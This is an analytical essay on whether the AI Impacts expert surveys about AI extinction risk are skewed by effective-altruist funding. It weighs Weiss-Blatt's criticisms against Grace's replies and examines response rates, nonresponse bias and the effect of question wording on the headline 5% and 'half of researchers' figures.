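# Are expert surveys on AI risk compromised by effective altruist funding and advocacy?

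## The surveys, who paid for them, and the accusation of bias

Expert surveys on AI risk ask artificial intelligence researchers when machines will match or overtake human abilities, and how likely this is to end in catastrophe. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, has run four times since 2016 under its co-founder Katja Grace. By far the most widely cited result is that the median respondent puts the chance that advanced AI ends in human extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%.

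Critics distrust the figure because of who funds and runs the survey. AI Impacts gets much of its money from funders with links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and treats preventing AI catastrophe as one of its main priorities. The critics argue that an alarming result is weaker evidence if people who already fear AI pay for the survey and choose like-minded people to run it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has pressed this charge hardest, and Grace rejects it.

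### Four rounds of one survey

The design has hardly changed. Each time, Grace's team found email addresses for researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues and sent them nearly the same questionnaire. (AI researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, and NeurIPS and ICML are two of the most prestigious conferences.) In 2022 the team emailed a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 they emailed every author they could find from six venues.

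The last column of the table shows the answers to one question. The team told respondents to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Year | Venues | People invited | Respondents | Median for "extremely bad" |
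|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (random half of authors) | about 4,300 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 | 2,778 | 5% |
| 2024 | no results published by May 2026 | tens of thousands | – | – |

The 2016 head counts come from a 2018 paper by Grace and four co-authors. The 2022 and 2023 counts come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025. The later paper gives a 17% response rate for 2022, which implies the figure of 4,300 invitations. About 1,600 of the 2023 emails bounced.

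The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

As of May 2026, AI Impacts had not posted the results of its 2024 survey on its blog. Grace had described them as "coming soon" in the group's *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods that she posted on October 31, 2025, and that was still the blog's newest item. Earlier rounds came out faster. AI Impacts put up its web page on the 2022 survey the day the survey closed, and news outlets were reporting the 2023 findings within three months. A long delay has many innocent explanations, and Grace is right that publication is slow and costly, but anyone who worries about selective reporting can reasonably ask for the 2024 results.

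### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest EA-aligned grant-maker, recommended a $345,000 grant to AI Impacts for "an expert survey on progress in artificial intelligence". It filed the grant under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the grant as *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and dates it to August 2023, two months before the invitations for that year's survey went out.

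In their journal paper, Grace and colleagues name two funders for the project, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn backs. They do not give amounts or say how the money was split between the two survey rounds.

Both funders also supported AI Impacts more broadly. In a year-end update, Stewart and Grace (2022) thanked Tallinn for $546,000, given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy for $364,893 to cover three months. These sums are larger than the survey grant. They matter to the accusation of bias because a group depends on a funder for salaries at least as much as for any single project.

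In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, pledged AI Impacts up to $250,000 to rerun the 2016 survey. FTX went bankrupt that November, and AI Impacts did not get the grant. The 2022 survey had closed on August 3, so the team collected its answers while expecting FTX to pay. Someone strict about conflicts of interest would therefore count FTX as a funder.

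Neither the FTX pledge nor the 2023 grant can have influenced the wording of the question behind the headline figure in the table, which dates from 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all its questions, including that one, were identical to those of 2016. Influence is harder to rule out for the questions that ask directly for the probability of human extinction. Two of them were added in 2022 and a third in 2023, when the disputed money was already in view.

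In the journal paper's acknowledgments, Grace and colleagues thank nearly fifty people for "help with this research". They include Tallinn; Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive; Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked on AI there; and Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund. The list also includes people well outside that circle, such as the statistician Nate Silver. It shows that the funders and the researchers knew each other and talked about the work, which is unsurprising in such a small field, but it doesn't show what the help consisted of. It would be a real problem if a funder had suggested questions before the survey went out, but not if one had only passed on a useful contact. Medical journals commonly require authors to state what part a sponsor played in the design, analysis and reporting of a study. The funding note here has no such statement, and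 a single sentence from the team would do much to clear this up.

### Weiss-Blatt's case

Weiss-Blatt made her argument in April 2023, in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She mainly criticized a video in which the technology critic Tristan Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin cited the 2022 survey three times. She disputed their use of the number and objected that few people had answered the extinction questions. She also criticized the people who had produced the survey.

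Weiss-Blatt starts with AI Impacts' institutional ties. Its fiscal sponsor, the charity that receives donations on its behalf, was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that the money received through MIRI was earmarked for AI Impacts and did not come from MIRI's general funds. She also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and its grant-making funds, and a computing hardware company. Earlier supporters included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. She mentions the FTX pledge too.

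Weiss-Blatt also objects to the researchers' backgrounds. Grace had worked with both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity (!!)". One colleague, Zach Stein-Perlman, described himself as an aspiring rationalist and effective altruist. Another, Ben Weinstein-Raun, had spent years at MIRI. Weiss-Blatt compares the team researching AI safety to the anti-vaccine activist Robert F. Kennedy Jr. researching vaccine safety, with "the same inherent bias". She also says it is no coincidence that the survey had not appeared in any peer-reviewed journal.

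The facts about funding and affiliation are accurate, and AI Impacts discloses most of them itself. The comparison with Kennedy is weaker than it sounds. An activist who studies vaccine safety decides for himself what counts as an injury and whether the vaccine caused it, so his beliefs directly affect the finding. Grace's team reports what other people believe. The team's own opinions can still influence the results through the choice of whom to ask and how to ask it, but the answers come from several thousand respondents who have no obligation to AI Impacts. The comparison is also persuasive partly because Kennedy is wrong about vaccines. Nobody has established in the same way that Grace is wrong about AI, and a reader who already thinks so will find the comparison more persuasive than it ought to be.

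Early in 2024, after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers shared Weiss-Blatt's unease and suspected that EA had influenced the framing of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, had read the questions and declined to take part. Weiss-Blatt told the magazine that people were "reconsidering letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the industry and its regulation.

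Since then she has widened the charge from one survey to a network. The show notes on Play Podcasts for an undated interview with her describe AI safety organizations that spread fear through "questionable surveys", messaging and media influence, funded with hundreds of millions from groups tied to EA. In a December 2025 article on a radical protest group, she named Moskovitz and Tallinn as billionaires who fund the "AI existential risk" world. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) attacked a documentary for treating the same circle too gently. She reports in that piece that Harris's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who work on existential risk.

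That grant shows that money from donors worried about AI reaches both the people who produce survey figures and the people who quote them. It doesn't show a flaw in the survey. A campaign can misrepresent a sound poll, and if that is the problem, the remedy is to read the poll itself.

### Grace's reply

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace agrees that it is reasonable in general to ask where research money comes from, but says she would be surprised if it mattered here, for two reasons. Money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little incentive to go out of its way to please anyone. And a lot of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, who get $50 each. The payment is meant to persuade people with no special interest in the subject to answer, and so to reduce the bias that arises when they don't. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing that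 bias only to take on a social obligation to reintroduce it.

The point about payments has some merit. In 2023 the team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each made up of 5% of the addresses, and extended the offer to everyone after the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. People who wanted a skewed sample would have had no reason to do this, though Grace concedes that a team that merely wanted to look unbiased might also pay respondents. By her own round figures, $50 to 2,000 people, the payments came to $100,000, which is under a third of the Open Philanthropy grant if the whole grant went to the 2023 round. The rest presumably paid for staff and running costs, with the usual incentives that come with funding.

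Grace's point that money is easy to find can also be used against her. It is easy to find because a few rich donors think AI may be catastrophic and want to know more about it. It might have stayed as easy to find after three survey rounds with a median of zero, but neither Grace nor her critics can know, since the median has never been zero.

Both of Grace's arguments leave a more serious worry unanswered, because it involves no pressure on anyone. A funder who fears AI can look for researchers who already fear it and pay them to do what they would have done anyway. Everyone then acts in good faith. The researchers ask about extinction because it seems to them the obvious thing to ask about, and they find a given phrase neutral because everyone they work with does. Grace's reply is about the incentive to please funders, which doesn't matter if the funder has picked researchers who already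 agree.

She came closer to this version when she told Scientific American that, to the extent the criticism is "that we are EAs", "it's probably hard to head off". She added that she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that beliefs at AI Impacts are more varied than outsiders assume. This offers some reassurance, because a researcher who has worked through the best case against her own view is less likely to write a questionnaire that assumes that case is wrong. But it is evidence about her character, and evidence about the survey itself would be more useful to a reader.

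The team registered the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance, which limits how much anyone can pick among results afterward, and posted the full questions and the anonymized data. Weiss-Blatt based her critique on the anonymized answers from 2022. The published findings also include many results that a campaigner would rather leave out. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research. The answers to that last question were much the same in 2022, so a team set on pleasing alarmed donors would have had good reason to drop it, but the team asked it again in 2023.

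Weiss-Blatt's complaint about the lack of peer review is out of date. It was accurate when made, since the 2022 survey had then appeared only on AI Impacts' website. But the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the nearly identical 2016 survey in 2018, so reviewers had already accepted the basic method, and in October 2025 the same journal published the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The associate editor for that paper was Virginia Dignum, who is known for her work on responsible AI and is not part of the extinction-risk community. Critics can still fairly say that the 2023 results circulated for some 21 months before a journal published them. Peer review is in any case a poor test for bias of this kind, as experience in medicine has shown.

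### How to tell whether a funder has tilted the result

Researchers can measure the influence of funders on research. The standard demonstration is a review of drug and medical device studies from Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017, gathering 75 papers that compared the results of such studies by sponsor. Studies with industry money were about 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and about 34% more likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. The industry studies did about as well as the others on the usual checklists for bias, and they did better on one item, keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment.

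As in drug research, a sponsored AI survey can pass the ordinary checks on method and still be biased. Grace's list of the ESPAI's strengths is a good one, but drug companies could often list similar strengths for their own studies. Lundh and colleagues could detect sponsorship bias only because many teams with different sponsors had studied the same kinds of product. The ESPAI's three published rounds all come from one team with much the same backers, so nobody can calculate or rule out a funding effect from those rounds alone. The closest equivalent to the Cochrane test is to compare the ESPAI with surveys run by other teams with different funders.

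Weiss-Blatt does not accuse AI Impacts of inventing answers, which would be foolish because anyone can inspect the data. Any bias would therefore have to come from who answers, what the team asks, or what others choose to quote, and a reader can look for it there. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the median risk estimate should drop when people with a special interest in the subject are excluded. Rewording a loaded question should change the answers, and the team has reworded several questions.

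Readers can check the quotations by comparing a news story with the paper. In a *TIME* profile of Grace, Pillay (2024) wrote that AI researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give such research more priority than it has now, and the other 30% wanted the same or less.

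## Checking who answered, and what "half of AI researchers" leaves out

The surveys' most famous claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It comes from a single question that 162 people answered in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10%.

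### How the claim spread

Harris and Raskin did the most to make the line famous. In "The AI Dilemma", the talk that Weiss-Blatt criticized, they presented it as the view of half of "over 700 top academics and researchers", as she reported in Techdirt. On Harris's website this became half of AI researchers, according to Sundin's May 2023 fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. By then, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had also written in Time that half the field's researchers "give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had built a New York Times essay around the claim, asking readers to imagine boarding an airplane after half its engineers had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board.

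The journalist Kara Swisher told Harris in an interview that the figure rested on one question with around 150 responses, and he replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports the exchange, which it places weeks before the New York Times essay.

Sundin also objected to the airplane comparison. Nobody in 2023 knew how to build the kind of AI in question, so he likened the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of a 10% estimate, but it is less reassuring than he seems to intend, because engineers who don't know how a machine will work can't promise that it is safe either.

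The airplane comparison returned in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic started a public debate about the odds of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The article does not mention a survey. It quotes odds from named people, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who has said 10% to 20%. At least in that account, the opinions of a few prominent people had replaced "half of AI researchers". It is easier to question those people about their reasons than to question anonymous survey respondents, but their opinions don't show how common such views are.

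### What the 2022 answers can support

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in 2023 and counted 81 people who had answered 10% or more, a figure that Weiss-Blatt and Sundin both repeat. The table lists her count with the other 2022 numbers. The surveys' 5% headline figure comes from the impact question.

| 2022 survey | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 4,271 | 100% |
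| Answered at least part of the survey | 738 | 17% |
| Answered the impact question | 559 | 13% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | about 268 | 6% |
| Answered the question about losing control of AI | 162 | 4% |
| Gave extinction or disempowerment at least 10% | 81 | 2% |

The critics are right to object to "half of AI researchers", because the figure is 81 of the 162 people who answered one question. The team invited only researchers with recent papers at two machine learning conferences, and 17% of them took the survey. Harris and his co-authors also overstated the number of people behind the figure, since the 700 had answered some part of the survey and most of them never saw this question. "Extinction" is narrower than the question's wording, which also covers humanity permanently losing control of its future.

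The survey software chose at random who would see the question, which let the team ask more questions without making the survey longer for anyone. Grace and colleagues report that more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Some critics therefore go too far when they imply that nearly everyone who saw the question skipped it. The Daily Beast complained that only 3% of the experts contacted "answered the question at all", and Sundin gave the question a response rate of 4%. (The figures differ because The Daily Beast counted a similar question, which 149 people answered, with a median of 5%.) Weiss-Blatt was more careful on this point than others who took up her argument, and wrote that a much smaller percentage "were asked".

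The difference matters because a random subset of respondents gives a less precise estimate for the whole group, but not a biased one. For 162 people who split evenly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. If every respondent had seen the question, the share answering 10% or more would probably have fallen between 42% and 58%. The margin depends almost entirely on how many people answer, which is why pollsters can use samples of similar size for small and large countries. Weiss-Blatt's remark that there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers therefore barely affects it.

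Other answers suggest that the even split was not due to chance. On the impact question, which went to everyone, 48% of 559 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023 the team asked a new random subset the question about losing control, and 51% of 661 people answered 10% or more.

Grace's reply on this point also needs correcting. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she denies that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions, and says that 95% of respondents answered one version or another. That is true of the 2023 survey, which the FAQ discusses. In the 2022 survey, which the critics were responding to, the two versions together got 311 answers, from 42% of respondents.

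Stated accurately, the 2022 result is that about half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. The respondents were 17% of the authors invited from two leading machine learning conferences. Harris could have fixed most of the slogan's inaccuracy by writing "half of those who answered". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), an article on a different survey of AI researchers, used similar wording when it reported that "more than half of those questioned" wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

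Even the accurate sentence covers only one side of the results. A quarter of those who answered the impact question in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Sundin joked that a headline writer could just as well have announced a 50% chance of paradise. He found that 110 people, or 20%, gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, compared with 50 people, or 9%, for an extremely bad one.

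The 2023 round of the survey is the better one to quote now because it had nearly four times as many respondents. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### What the silent majority could change

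These percentages describe only the people who took the survey, who in 2023 were 15% of those the team could reach. If the other 85% hold different views, the results are off by an unknown amount, an error statisticians call nonresponse bias. Inviting twice as many people would not reduce this bias if the pattern of replies stayed the same. It would only shrink the margin of error, making the results look more accurate than they are.

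Grace defends the response rate as normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. This comparison shows that her team did a competent job, but a survey with a typical response rate can still have a badly skewed sample.

A worked example gives an idea of how much is at stake. On the 2023 impact question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, which is why the median was 5%. Now picture 100 invited researchers. Fifteen of them answer, and about nine of the fifteen say 5% or more. For the median of all 100 to stay at 5%, at least 50 people must hold that view, so about 41 of the 85 silent ones have to share it. As an equation, where *x* is the share of silent researchers who would say 5% or more:

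0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *x* = 50%, so *x* ≈ 49%

The median for everyone invited would therefore fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the researchers who didn't respond would have said 5% or more, compared with 58% of those who answered. Nine-point gaps between people who answer surveys and people who don't are not unusual, so the 5% median is not a precise measurement of what the field believes.

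The gap between those who responded and those who didn't would have to be much larger to bring the median down to zero. At least half of everyone invited would have to put the chance at exactly zero. In 2022, the year for which AI Impacts gives the number of zeros, 25% of respondents did. Since 17% of those invited responded, about 55% of those who didn't respond would also have to say zero, more than twice the share among respondents. Some groups do differ that much, but there would have to be a strong reason, such as an invitation that put off nearly everyone who thought the danger imaginary.

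### Evidence on who took part

Grace's team tried to avoid sending such an invitation. The 2023 email described the subject as "the future of AI progress", and the opening page of AI Impacts' posted copy of the 2022 questionnaire called it "a study of progress in artificial intelligence". Neither mentioned risk, though the 2023 email linked to earlier rounds of the survey and gave some of the researchers' names and affiliations, so a curious or well-informed recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about it. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

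In 2022 Grace also sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. Before reminders, response rates were 8% or 9% for each logo. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email and favoring whatever seemed to work. She doesn't mention that a MIRI logo could attract some worried researchers and repel an equal number of skeptical ones, which would shift the answers without changing the response rate. To rule this out, she would need to compare people's answers under each logo as well as how many replied.

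Grace's argument about people who quit partway is strong for the 2023 survey. If questions about extinction annoyed skeptics, many of them should have quit on reaching them, but 95% of respondents finished. Grace calculates that even if the missing 5% were the least worried, and another 5% of the least worried had skipped the later extinction question, the medians would still be 5%.

The same argument is weaker for 2022, the year that produced the famous figure, because only 73% of respondents finished the survey and 179 of the 738 didn't answer the impact question. They may have skipped it because they were bored or busy. If all 179 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, the share giving 10% or more falls from 48% to 36%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it rises to 61%. Defenders of the survey who quote the 95% should add that it comes from a different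 round than the claim about half of researchers.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who answered in 2023 and 589 who did not. They say in their abstract that most groups responded at similar rates, which is generous. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invited researcher. That fits the suspicion of Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that surveys like this probably attract more junior people. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't answer work requests from strangers.

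These gaps seem to have had little effect on the headline number. The median on the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, almost the same as in the whole sample. Researchers who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and their median on the extinction questions was 10%, so fuller participation from them would have raised the result. The main exception is people with more than 20 years in their field. 48% of them gave 5% or more, so their median is slightly below the headline figure. Still, these comparisons can only correct for traits that surveyors can look up, not for attitudes such as finding talk of extinction silly.

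The best evidence that worried researchers did not respond in disproportionate numbers comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer for people with a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the remaining respondents did too, so the median without them would still be 5%. Grace makes a similar check with respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%, and people who had given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey to raise concerns about it.

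A small study shows how much self-selection can change survey answers when people know the topic beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Soares, the president of MIRI and a co-author of the book. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both questionnaires gave a median probability in the 40–60% range for human extinction or similar disempowerment. The question was adapted from one that AI researchers answered in 2023, with a median of 5%.

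The gap between the two surveys doesn't measure selection alone, because they differ in many other ways. Faculty and academic researchers made up only 9% of the Harvard audience. The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and it had them choose from ranges, whereas the researchers typed in a number. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in between. Even so, a survey that mainly attracted worried people would presumably have results much closer to Harvard's than to those of the researcher survey, in which a quarter of respondents answered zero.

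One detail of the Harvard study counts against Grace's best argument. Kestin and Soares found no significant link, before the talk, between how much attendees had heard about the subject and how high they put the risk. Newcomers arrived about as worried as everyone else, so people who have thought little about a topic may still have a leaning when they choose to take part. However, there were only 16 newcomers, and they knew from the event's title what to expect, while Grace's emails were vague. Her check is still good evidence, but it depends on that vagueness having kept people from deciding whether to respond based on the topic.

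Some researchers declined to take part because of the subject. Dietterich, who turned down his invitation, told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. In 2024 Grace added a link that let people say why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, twelve used it, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions. One objected to helping a campaign to slow AI down, and the other objected that long-term risks were drawing attention away from systemic problems.

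Grace takes this to mean that such refusals might explain about 10% of the nonresponse, though she thinks that figure is probably too high and that the effect would be small even if it were right. She is right that the effect would be small at 10%. If a tenth of the nonrespondents had refused for such reasons and would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, about 53% of everyone invited would still say 5% or more. The median drops below 5% once the refusers reach about 16% of nonrespondents. Two out of twelve is 17%, but twelve replies are far too few to establish whether the true share is above or below 16%, so they don't show that the median would stay at 5% or more.

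Larger payments could settle whether the researchers who didn't respond would have answered differently. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring what difference it makes. Her team could pick a few hundred nonrespondents at random and offer enough to get nearly all of them to answer. With 400 replies, the team could estimate the share who say 5% or more to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the nine-point gap that would lower the median.

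## Checking how wording changed the answers

How the team phrased the questions also affected the survey's answers, and greatly affected its forecasts of dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The earlier date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone that respondents are told to assume in the impact question. The later date is for full automation of labor (FAOL), when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, the team told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

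An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should nearly coincide, yet in all three published rounds the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than sixty years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team asked each respondent only one of the two questions, so individuals weren't contradicting themselves, but two random groups of researchers should agree far more closely than this.

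Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, though they point to differences in the set-up. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research might therefore give a later date for FAOL, but they would have to be very pessimistic to add seventy years. The FAOL group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate just before answering could easily lead people to give a later date. In the paper's preprint, Grace and colleagues add two guesses from their experience of testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they picture occupations but not when they picture tasks, or they may estimate when employers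 will adopt the machines, despite being told not to. A simple test of whether the earlier occupation questions affect the answers would be to show the list of occupations to half of the HLMI group.

The format of the question matters too. The team asked half of the respondents how many years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The answers in years imply a 50% chance after 17 years, and the answers in probabilities imply 34 years.

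The team produced those two figures by fitting curves to the answers and averaging the curves. The next table gives the medians of the answers respondents typed, taken from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis on AI Impacts' website.

| What the team asked for | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
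| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI typically said in 20 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30%. One reason may be that doubters can answer 0% for a given year, while the other format pushes them to name a date. Some wrote "never" anyway, which the team recorded as 100 million years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both formats, so the format can't be the cause.

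Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event and combines their forecasts, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He would prefer that people quote a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. A range is more informative than a single year, but this one averages two conflicting sets of answers and may not match what any group of researchers believes.

Gaps like these can appear even when a survey team is unbiased. Most likely, many respondents had no settled date and worked one out on the spot, using whatever the question had just made them think about. That is a good reason to distrust any single year from the survey, including 2047.

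### Four questions about catastrophe

Rewording made much less difference to the answers about catastrophe. Besides the impact question, which offers five possible outcomes of HLMI, the team wrote three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, they asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this. The second version, which is the source of the claim about "half of AI researchers", specifies loss of control as the cause. The third, added in 2023, is the general version limited to the next 100 years.

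| Question | Year | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under 50% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from losing control of AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 50% |
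| The same, from losing control of AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(The entry "under 50%" follows from the median of 5%.)

In both years, the median probability was higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI by any route. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. AI Impacts offered two explanations in 2022. One was noise, since different people answered each version and the medians could differ by chance. The other was the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging a story likely because it fits their picture of how such things happen. A definite cause makes the story easier to picture, even though adding one can only lower the true probability.

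The pattern appeared again in 2023 with far larger groups, which makes noise a less likely explanation than it was with about 150 people per question. Given the spread of answers, chance alone would produce a gap in the means as large as that year's less than 1% of the time. Naming the vivid cause probably raised people's estimates slightly. The share giving 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10% because people tend to answer in round numbers. The claim about "half of AI researchers" therefore depends on the wording that produced the highest answers. In 2022, the general version would have supported only "fewer than half".

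The table has another inconsistency, which matters more for anyone who quotes averages. An "extremely bad" outcome presumably includes extinction, so it should be at least as likely as extinction. But in 2023 its mean probability on the impact question was 9%, against 14% to 19% for the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as close, which is true of the medians but not of the means. A respondent could defend the difference, for example by thinking that AI short of HLMI might kill everyone or that disempowerment wouldn't be so bad, but the question format seems a likelier cause. On the impact question, people divide 100% among five outcomes, so they can only raise the probability of catastrophe by lowering that of another outcome, while on the extinction questions they just type a number.

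This also casts doubt on the apparent drop in worry between 2022 and 2023. Only the impact question shows a drop, and the means on the two extinction questions from 2022 barely moved. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team changed the order and flow of the questions between rounds. Half of the 2023 respondents rated a list of other AI dangers before they reached the impact question, which may have led them to shift some probability toward milder harms. Anyone could check this by comparing the two halves' answers in the posted data.

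### What the questions take for granted

In Scientific American, Dietterich mainly objects that respondents must assume HLMI will exist to answer some questions, though not every AI researcher accepts that it will. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that the impact question requires this assumption, and people who quote its 5% should say so. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk of that outcome from HLMI at 2.5%.

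But assuming HLMI can't explain the headline number, because none of the three extinction questions includes that assumption and their medians are the same or higher. Dietterich's broader charge, that the survey comes from a "doomer" perspective, is harder to settle from the results.

Van Erven complains that the survey doesn't say how AI would cause extinction and is unclear about what the AI could do and when. He is right about the general extinction question, in which "future AI advances" could mean almost anything. But specifying a mechanism might not help as he hopes. When the team specified a cause in one version, people gave higher estimates, and a longer, more detailed story could raise them further for the same psychological reason. Asking people to explain their estimates would be more useful, because readers could then see what mechanism each person had in mind.

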